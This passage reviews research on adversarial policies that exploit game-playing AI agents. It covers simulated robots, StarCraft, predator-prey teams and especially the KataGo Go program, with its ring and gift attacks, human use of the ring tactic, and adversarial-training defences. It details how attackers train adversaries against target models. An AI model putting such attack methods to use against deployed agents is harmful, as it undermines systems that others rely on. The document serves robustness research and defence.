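The 86% win rate is from the best of five adversaries. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random starting points, the average win rate was slightly above 50%, close to that of the normal blocker. Guo and colleagues also reran the 2019 method on You Shall Not Pass, and the runner avoided losing in about half the games. The best result is still the right lower bound to report on exploitability, since an attacker can discard the failures. The average roughly indicates how many attempts an attacker would need.

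Wu and colleagues tried to make success more reliable by giving the training algorithm more information about the target. Their adversary builds a model of the target from observed play. Its training favours moves that change what the target does next, especially when the target's choice appears to depend heavily on the adversary's behaviour. Over eight runs, the new method won an average of 60% of games at You Shall Not Pass, and 100% in a simulated version of the table-tennis game Pong, where the older method won 90%. It reached a 50% win rate at You Shall Not Pass after about 11 million steps instead of 20 million. Giving the adversary the target's real network instead of the model made almost no difference, so black-box access was about as good as white-box access in these games. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also has the adversary imitate the target to anticipate its moves.

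### Games that are not quite zero-sum

The 2019 method trains an adversary to maximise its own reward, which hurts the target only if one side's gain is the other's loss. Many games depart slightly from that condition. In the version of StarCraft II that Guo and colleagues used, players earn extra reward during the game for collecting resources and killing enemy units, so an adversary can earn a lot from resources without harming the target. Guo and colleagues therefore trained their adversary to maximise the difference between its own expected reward and the target's, assuming that an attacker can observe or infer the target's reward.

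The StarCraft target was strong by the experiment's standards, winning more than 94% of games against each of the game's built-in computer opponents on a small map made for training. The new adversary won 98% of games against it, compared with 31% for the older method. An adversary trained only to hurt the target, ignoring its own reward, never won or tied, because the players start in opposite corners and the target already had an army by the time the adversary found it.

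Guo and colleagues then repeated the masking test in all their games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target won or tied.

| Game | 2019 method, target sees | 2019 method, target blinded | New method, target sees | New method, target blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
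| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

The first two rows confirm the original finding. In Sumo Humans, blinding the target has almost no benefit, and its outright wins against the older method's adversary fell from 34% to 12%. Confusion through the target's observations therefore explains only some of the adversaries' victories well.

In StarCraft II, the new adversary still won most of its games against a blinded target. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may simply have been the stronger player. If so, it would be a counter-policy but not an adversarial policy under the test that Wang and colleagues later proposed. The retraining results also support this explanation. After practising against this adversary, the target won 83% of its games against an ordinary StarCraft opponent, up from 46%, as one might expect after practice with a strong player.

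In Sumo Ants, the adversary exploited a flaw in the rules rather than in the target. Under the original rules, a player that falls without having touched its opponent gets a draw. The adversary learned to throw itself to the ground immediately and avoided defeat in about 88% of games, almost always by drawing. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule in their own version, so their adversaries could not have found the trick.

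An attacker may not need to practise against the exact target. Guo and colleagues trained adversaries against mediocre agents that won only 18% of games, on average, against the well-trained ones. The adversary trained against a mediocre runner beat it in 93% of games and the well-trained runner in 77%. Their main adversaries also worked, to varying degrees, against a second agent from the same game. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary avoided defeat in 89% of games against its original target and 60% against the other runner. In Sumo Ants, the figures were 89% and 88%, because the adversary's trick depended on the rules and so worked against both agents.

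### Teams, bystanders and partial views

In all these contests, a single adversary faced a single target and could observe the game well. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) removed both conditions. Its targets were teams of simulated predators chasing faster prey, and the adversary controlled the prey, which could see only some of the predators at any moment. The method trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators and lets these policies share experience, because some of these situations are too rare to learn from alone.

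The attack cut the predators' performance to 52–59% of its level against prey that followed a simple fixed rule, depending on the kind of restriction. The fixed rule is a weak baseline, although in tests with two prey and three predators, prey trained by self-play clearly outperformed it under only one of the three kinds of restriction. Under one of the other two, the predators made a catch in 92% of games against self-play prey, 78% against prey trained with the 2019 approach, and 58% against prey trained with SUB-PLAY. Training the prey took about 46 minutes on average in the more demanding configuration, compared with 32 hours for the predators.

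The prey won mostly by racing to the edge of the map from different directions and staying there, even when they could not see the predators. This tactic was specific to the target, although it looks like a sensible way to escape. Against predators that followed hand-written rules, the same prey got caught slightly more often than prey using the simple rule. Ma and colleagues also tried to protect the predators, but five rounds of retraining did not stop the attack. Switching among several policies made almost no difference if the prey had practised against all of them. If the prey had practised against only a third, the effect of switching ranged from weakening the attack by 43% to strengthening it by 10%.

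An adversary may not have to take part in the target's game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that share an environment with the target but neither fight nor help it. The bystanders earn reward when the target suffers damage or falls behind in its task, so the attacker needn't know the target's reward. They reduced the target's win rate by 87 to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, by 80% in a highway-driving simulator and by 40% at a simulated junction. Because the bystanders also earn reward for simply getting in the way, these figures do not show how much of the drop came from the targets' mistakes and how much from obstruction.

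TiZero, the football agent tested with the MADRID search, trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, much more than the robots did. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) represented each starting position by the coordinates of the ball and 20 players, and let play run for up to 128 steps. Their 51 reference policies were 48 snapshots from earlier in TiZero's training and three simple built-in bots. Besides its trouble with the offside rule, TiZero wasted chances close to the opposing goal and sometimes scored own goals, in positions that weaker policies handled better.

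### From small robots to the agents of 2026

All these experiments were simulated, and most of the targets were small. The parts of the robots' networks that Gleave and colleagues analysed had two layers of 64 units each. The win rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often the far larger agents of 2026 would lose. The experiments do show that an agent can look competent against every opponent its developers have tried and still lose to one trained with a few hours of computing. They also give a reason to doubt that self-play must have removed such weaknesses, since the robots had trained by self-play for up to 68 times as long as their adversaries. TiZero's errors suggest that heavier training does not remove every weakness, although those errors came from starting positions that MADRID had chosen.

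The attack may cost more against an agent built on a large language model. A simulator can run 20 million steps overnight on an ordinary computer, but such an agent needs much more computing for every decision, and its provider may charge for each one. The agent also learns largely from human text, so it may not have the particular gaps that self-play leaves.

A language-model agent may be more exposed in another respect. A robot's opponent can influence only the few dozen numbers in the robot's input that describe the opponent's body. In a written negotiation, the opponent writes much of what the target reads, so it is hard to distinguish making a move from tampering with the input. This is a disadvantage if vulnerability grows with the share of the input that an opponent controls, but a comparison between two robot bodies is weak evidence for such a general rule.

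Methods for finding weaknesses have carried over to language models more directly. Samvelyan adapted the kind of search used on TiZero, altering prompts instead of football positions and keeping the prompts most likely to produce undesirable answers. Meta used the resulting method, Rainbow Teaming, to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

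## Does superhuman skill protect an agent?

The robots that lost to fallen opponents were small agents with modest skills, so a much stronger agent might do better. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues had already beaten a replica of AlphaZero, but it was less clearly superhuman than KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica's strength was anywhere from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human.

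### Go, KataGo and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is "dead" if its owner can't prevent its capture, and human players usually don't play out the capture. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

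David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it learned mainly by self-play. For any position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play directly from the move probabilities, in which case it plays "without search" and is about as good as a weak professional. Normally it uses the network to guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. To decide what to examine next, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

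V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions examined after *c*, p(c) is the network's probability for *c*, n(c) is the number of positions examined after *c*, N is the total for all moves, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely explored. Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. A move with V = 0.6, p = 0.5 and n = 80 scores 0.66, while a move with V = 0.5, p = 0.3 and n = 10 scores 0.77, so the search explores the second move next. On the opponent's turns, it applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view. KataGo then generally plays the move it has explored most.

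The program's search effort is measured in *visits*, the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits. At 512, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the best human, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of games.

### Training the adversary

The attack combined Gleave and colleagues' 2019 approach with AlphaZero's training procedure. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It began with a random network because the team had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, and because a random start made the adversary more likely to find odd weaknesses than to become a better Go player.

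The adversary's search chose its own moves by a rule like the one above. As in Timbers and colleagues' method, it drew KataGo's replies from the move probabilities of KataGo's network. An ordinary search assumes strong replies, so it rejects any plan that a good reply would ruin. The adversary's search could keep such a plan if KataGo's network gave the good reply a low probability.

This model is exact when KataGo plays without search but only approximate when it searches. The team also built a version that simulated KataGo's whole search for every predicted reply. That multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used it only in limited tests.

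A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the team used a *curriculum*, a series of targets of increasing strength. KataGo's developers release networks from its entire training history, which let the adversary start against an old, weak one and move on to a later one whenever it was winning more than half its games. Even lost games were useful, because the adversary's network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board at the end.

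### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres. That is at most 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, which is estimated at 15,881 V100-days or more.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed, although it had not captured the scattered stones. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for empty areas that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won with its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted, on average, that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away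 from losing by 86.

Critics objected that KataGo had won these games by human standards, because human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. KataGo has optional features for playing this way, and some people suspected that these had caused it to pass. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched those features off. The rules they used were also among the most common in KataGo's training, and the network receives the rules as part of its input.

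The test was fair, since KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. But the critics are right that the result reveals little about how well KataGo understands Go, because its error was about when to stop playing. The error was also shallow. One older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The trained adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits per move and none when it used 32 or more, although with a more accurate model of KataGo's search, the adversary won 88% at eight visits.

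The team then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing until all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was nearly as strong as the original in ordinary play. But the rule created a new weakness, because a player who is not allowed to pass can be forced to move first in a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

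### Capturing a circular group

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, this time with a longer curriculum. It had 28 stages, from an early network without search to the strongest network with 131,072 visits per move. The resulting adversary uses neither the passing trick nor the seki weakness, and it also beats KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
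|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows are based on few games, so the 72% figure could be off by about 12 points either way. The adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100-days, or about six years on a single V100 GPU. This was 14% as much computation as KataGo's training used, but it covered less than 2% as many games because each game against a target that searches deeply takes a lot of computation. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched target at 4,096 visits.

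An expert player on the team analysed one win in detail. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. On move 20, the adversary started a small group that looked dead by normal standards, in an area KataGo was coming to dominate. KataGo surrounded the group with a ring of stones, which the adversary then gradually surrounded over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

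The adversary tends to win or lose by a wide margin. Of eight games at ten million visits that the team published on its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails.

### Confident until the last moment

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures KataGo's group. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme. Anyone monitoring KataGo's confidence would therefore usually notice the problem too late to save the group.

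High confidence may also contribute to the mistake, since a player who is far ahead can safely ignore many threats. At one stage of training, the adversary captured large groups of various shapes. It was then beating the strongest network without search, but its results against a very early KataGo network were getting worse. After studying sample games, the team's expert suggested that the early network didn't recognize the traps either. Like human beginners, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them saved its stones by chance. If so, the strong network lost partly because it had learned not to make unnecessary moves.

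### Why the ring misleads the network

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To judge whether a large group is safe, the network has to count the group's liberties by relaying partial totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty's count can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, a count can travel all the way round to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and rate a doomed group as safe.

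A more complicated method of counting would avoid this, but self-play put little pressure on the network to learn one. Wu guessed that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

Several observations support this explanation. Wu edited many of the misjudged positions and found that breaking the ring removed the error, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Small rings cause no trouble, since they are common in ordinary games and a few layers can cover the whole shape. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built rings. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's internal activity differed most clearly in a few channels of its 26th layer. Still,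 Wu agreed that the explanation was unproven when RobertJasiek asked, in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, how anyone could know what the network had learned.

Wu also wrote there that the misjudgement became known in about 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them, although many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo.

### Would more search fix it?

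With unlimited search, a program would detect every capture in advance, so the practical question is how much search is enough. The adversary's win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, but they don't answer that question. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and those predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might therefore have won more games because the adversary's predictions were less accurate, even if its own judgement had not improved.

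The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. More search therefore does improve its judgement, and this amount of search is feasible for many uses.

But the adversary adapted when it trained against deeper search. In its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In its wins at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five decisive positions tested from games it had lost at one million visits. Even ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

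The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. Its network was also much smaller than KataGo's and needed about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. The table understates how often an opponent could win. In five of the nine games it lost when KataGo used one million visits, the adversary reached a winning position and then blundered. Simulating some of KataGo's search would have corrected all five blunders, and 100 simulated visits per reply were enough for three of them.

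### An opponent that loses to beginners

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also opened it to the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One flaw in these tests is that the adversary still predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network. The team doubted that a better model of human play would have made much difference, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

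Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human in ordinary play. This is the non-transitivity that Wang and colleagues require of an adversarial policy. It shows that at least one such cycle can survive at a superhuman level, although some theorists had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, which would mean that these cycles disappear among experts.

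### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues next ran the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games against such programs. One of the study's researchers, commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would still rate among the world's best 250. The adversary won these games with the same ring tactic. It was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and these programs replied differently. Wu tested both programs on positions with rings and found that they made the same misjudgement as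 KataGo. The low win rates therefore probably result from the difficulty of steering an unfamiliar program into such a position.

A person can do the steering better than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author of the study, learned the tactic from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the top-ranked KataGo bot, which someone outside the team ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the tactic against several programs, and a participant in the thread that RobertJasiek started mentioned that a player ranked only 5 kyu, a middling amateur level, had succeeded with it.

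These games show that using the exploit takes much less access and practice than discovering it. Pelrine never consulted KataGo's network during play and needed only a modest number of example games. To discover the exploit, the study's adversary needed grey-box access and about a million practice games, and it is fair to object that few opponents of a deployed agent would have both. KataGo is free to download, along with its old networks, but an agent available only through a company's servers would be harder to practise against. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could discover a weakness in an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. People have already done something close to this in Go, using the ring tactic to beat Tencent's program FineArt, which is not open-source.

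This kind of transfer depends on the programs sharing a flaw. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by self-play with convolutional networks, so a common weakness is not surprising. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They left testing strong agents in other games to later work, so their results don't establish whether chess engines, for example, have comparable weaknesses.

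### Was KataGo really superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes instead from Pelrine's wins that a program strong amateurs can beat should not count as superhuman. Some readers objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, at great expense. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their victories.

The rating estimates are also open to question. Wang and colleagues had no match between their version of KataGo and top professionals, so they started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins and worked through a chain of results between programs. They note that a 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. The chain also assumes transitivity, which fails when the adversary plays.

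More direct evidence comes from a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player. 천 (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, that Shin lost the first game badly, won the second, and won the third by 11.5 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already done so with the ring tactic.

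Shin received a two-stone handicap, which the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) valued at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so in both of Shin's wins KataGo recovered part of its initial deficit. The time limits also favoured Shin. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move.

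Shin does not seem to have used an exploit like the adversary's. The Seoul Shinmun article *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credited a strategy of securing territory and avoiding fights, which is a natural way to protect a lead. Shin did prepare with KataGo's strengths in mind. In the second game, Shin chose a long, standard opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, which settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Go programs used to misplay that opening, but the study author who commented on the 2023 essay said developers had already dealt with the problem in the top programs.

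In an interview for the newspaper Busan Ilbo, 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, quoted Shin as saying that games without a handicap were still too hard for humans, even at their best. That supports calling KataGo superhuman in the usual sense that it outplays the best humans on equal terms when they play normal Go. Shin, the world's best player, took a two-stone head start and won two games out of three, whereas an amateur who knew about the rings had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The two results are not directly comparable, because the versions of KataGo differed and its developers had begun training it on ring positions in the meantime. Even so, the gap is far too large for playing strength to explain.

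## Can a known agent be made robust to new opponents?

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began to repair the ring weakness in December 2022. Conditions were good because Wu knew exactly which tactic to defend against, a Go novice can learn to stop it from a short explanation, and Go restricts an attacker to legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go to test defences partly for these reasons. They add that in a zero-sum game an agent need not, in principle, give up ordinary strength to become robust.

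Wu used *adversarial training*, training an agent on attacks or attackers so that it learns to withstand them. KataGo kept learning by self-play, but 0.08% of its games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's tactic. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other ring positions and Wu added them.

The original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had received five months of the new training. The adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 search visits per move. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks. The table's last column compares the computing used to train each adversary with that used to train the network it attacked.

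| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
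| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the original adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, not 10%, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. All these figures include the compute used to train the older adversary from which each new one started. Someone who already has the older adversary needs much less. The new adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 V100-days of further training, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

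In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added training positions from both attacks on the December network. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But the next adversary built a larger, oblong ring and again won most of its games.

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit, in a place where KataGo would normally capture one stone back. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. An adversary group that should have died then survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. More search largely prevents the mistake, and the adversary's win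 rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with the original ring tactic, also learned the new tactics from game records. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, reports that Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the large ring. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits with the narrower ring tactic that the team had trained against that network. Pelrine won with the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

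### Three definitions of robustness

Since zero exploitability is out of reach in Go, Tseng and colleagues proposed three weaker standards, which they think could also apply to other kinds of agents.

An agent is *human-robust* if its worst play is no worse than what an ordinarily skilled person would do. In the definition, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the agent's decisions to such a person. The agent fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Requiring intention excludes Go beginners who save their stones by making needless defensive moves. None of the defended Go programs met this standard. An amateur facing a ring attack would capture the small group inside the ring before it was too late.

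*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of producing a successful attacker. For a policy π and a tolerated failure rate p, it can be written as

R(π, p) = the smallest training cost of any adversary that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than π does. With p = 10%, for example, R is the cost of an adversary that wins 90% of the time. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments give only an upper limit on R, just as a trained opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability. One upper limit needs no experiment. A copy of π wins half its games against π, so reaching 50% can't cost more than π's own training did. An attacker who already has π's weights can reach 50% for nothing.

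*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which an agent's results against an adversary improve as it searches longer. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured this rate for each agent against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. Every defended agent needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy. Results improved much faster with added search against some of the other adversaries, including the gift adversary.

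A network can meet one of these standards and fail others. The December 2023 network could escape the gift attack by searching more deeply, but it still made a mistake that no competent amateur would make, and training the attack took only 6% as much compute as training the network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depended on people finding and recording the dangerous positions. Tseng and colleagues automated this. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the network until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill in ordinary play.

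In every round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its resistance to the adversaries of earlier rounds. Teaching it to beat a known attack took far less compute than finding the attack. Over nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 V100-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

After the ninth round, the team tested the final network against several adversaries it had never met:

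| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Total training cost, relative to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted from an early version of the original adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Trained from the finished original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Trained through all nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The adversary in the first row is the most informative. It started from a version that hadn't yet learned to build rings and, like an outsider facing the finished agent, had no access to the defender's earlier stages. It still discovered a ring attack. All the adversaries from the nine rounds had used rings too, mainly varying the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside. A person would see these as variations on one trick and, if able to stop one, could almost certainly stop the rest, but KataGo had learned to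 recognise particular versions without learning the general idea.

The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were meant to beat, so a team that stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly reported that its program was robust. But the ninth adversary beat all the networks from those rounds, even when those networks used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first tactic that worked a little.

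The defence weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from, though it was still far above human level.

### What the defences achieved

In *Beyond the Board*, their own summary, Tseng and colleagues argue in the defences' favour that new attacks on the defended programs needed more training than attacks on undefended KataGo. Their results support this when the attacker must beat a program that searches deeply. Undefended KataGo lost 82% of games to the original adversary even with a million visits. No adversary trained against the defended KataGo networks won more than 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Two of the three tested on the nine-round network beat it easily at 512 visits but rarely won at 4,096.

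At low search, the defences did not increase the compute needed for an attack. The restarted adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100-days of training. The original adversary needed more training to reach that level against the undefended network. The nine-round defence therefore offers little protection to an operator who has to keep search shallow for speed or cost.

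It is also hard to say how long the protection at high search would last. The two weaker adversaries had stopped improving when the team ended their training, but the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it suddenly found a tactic that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it never trained against more than 512.

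### Was the network's design to blame?

Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network counts liberties by passing totals between neighbouring points. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, lets every part of the input exchange information with every other part in a single layer. If passing information locally were the only cause, a transformer should not misjudge rings.

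Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type designed for images, to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best human, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary adapted from the original one beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The same adversary also did well against a small convolutional network trained similarly for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering.

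The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, and changing one stone to break the ring corrected the error. This makes it less likely that the network was simply too shallow to process a large board, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. The program also had only 563 V100-days of training, compared with 21,681 for the 2022 KataGo network. Adapting the old adversary to attack it took 409 V100-days, 73% as much compute as training the program itself.

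Combining convolutional and transformer layers gave more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated the two in a network called ResTNet, and trained it and an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong amateurs. The test of resistance to rings used 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from KataGo's games against the original adversary. Each network played 30 games from each position. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also the stronger player, winning 61% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network.

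ResTNet's result shows that network design affects how well a program handles rings. But nobody trained a new adversary against ResTNet, so we don't know how often one could win. Testing with only the original adversary can be misleading. Without further training, it won only 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, and if that had been the only test, the transformer would have looked almost safe.

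### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's training has continued, with ring positions included. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, in the number of liberties on each side and in how neighbouring groups interact, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. The network will still misjudge some large rings with unusual combinations of these features.

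Wu gave a further reason why rings are hard to learn. A group lives if it has two secure internal spaces, called eyes. An eye is usually false, meaning not secure, if the opponent holds two or more of its four corners. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because what look like two false eyes can keep the whole loop alive. A network trained mostly on ordinary groups applies the rule anyway. Human players also find this confusing at first, but they generally understand it once somebody explains it.

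The newest KataGo networks use transformers. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training them, though the playing engine could not yet run them. By early August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei was using them. Its *Transformers are here* describes significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It covers ordinary positions and includes no test against rings.

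Nobody appears to have published a new attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence of safety, because the 2023 and 2024 networks also resisted every known adversary until someone trained a new one. The new networks may well be better at judging rings, given ResTNet's results and the extra training examples. But the vision transformer was defeated, so the change of design may not have removed the weakness.

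### Training against many different opponents

Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because an agent trained this way seldom sees positions that copies of itself would not create. The obvious remedy is to train the agent against a varied population of opponents.

One general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a small set of policies. It computes how a careful player would mix them, trains a best response to that mixture, adds the new policy to the set and repeats. In a small game with exact best responses, this process ends at an equilibrium. In a large game, a learning algorithm supplies the best responses, and any weakness it fails to find stays in the agent.

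DeepMind used a *league* to train AlphaStar for the full version of StarCraft II. The main agents trained alongside exploiters, whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, but this ranking doesn't measure how exploitable it is.

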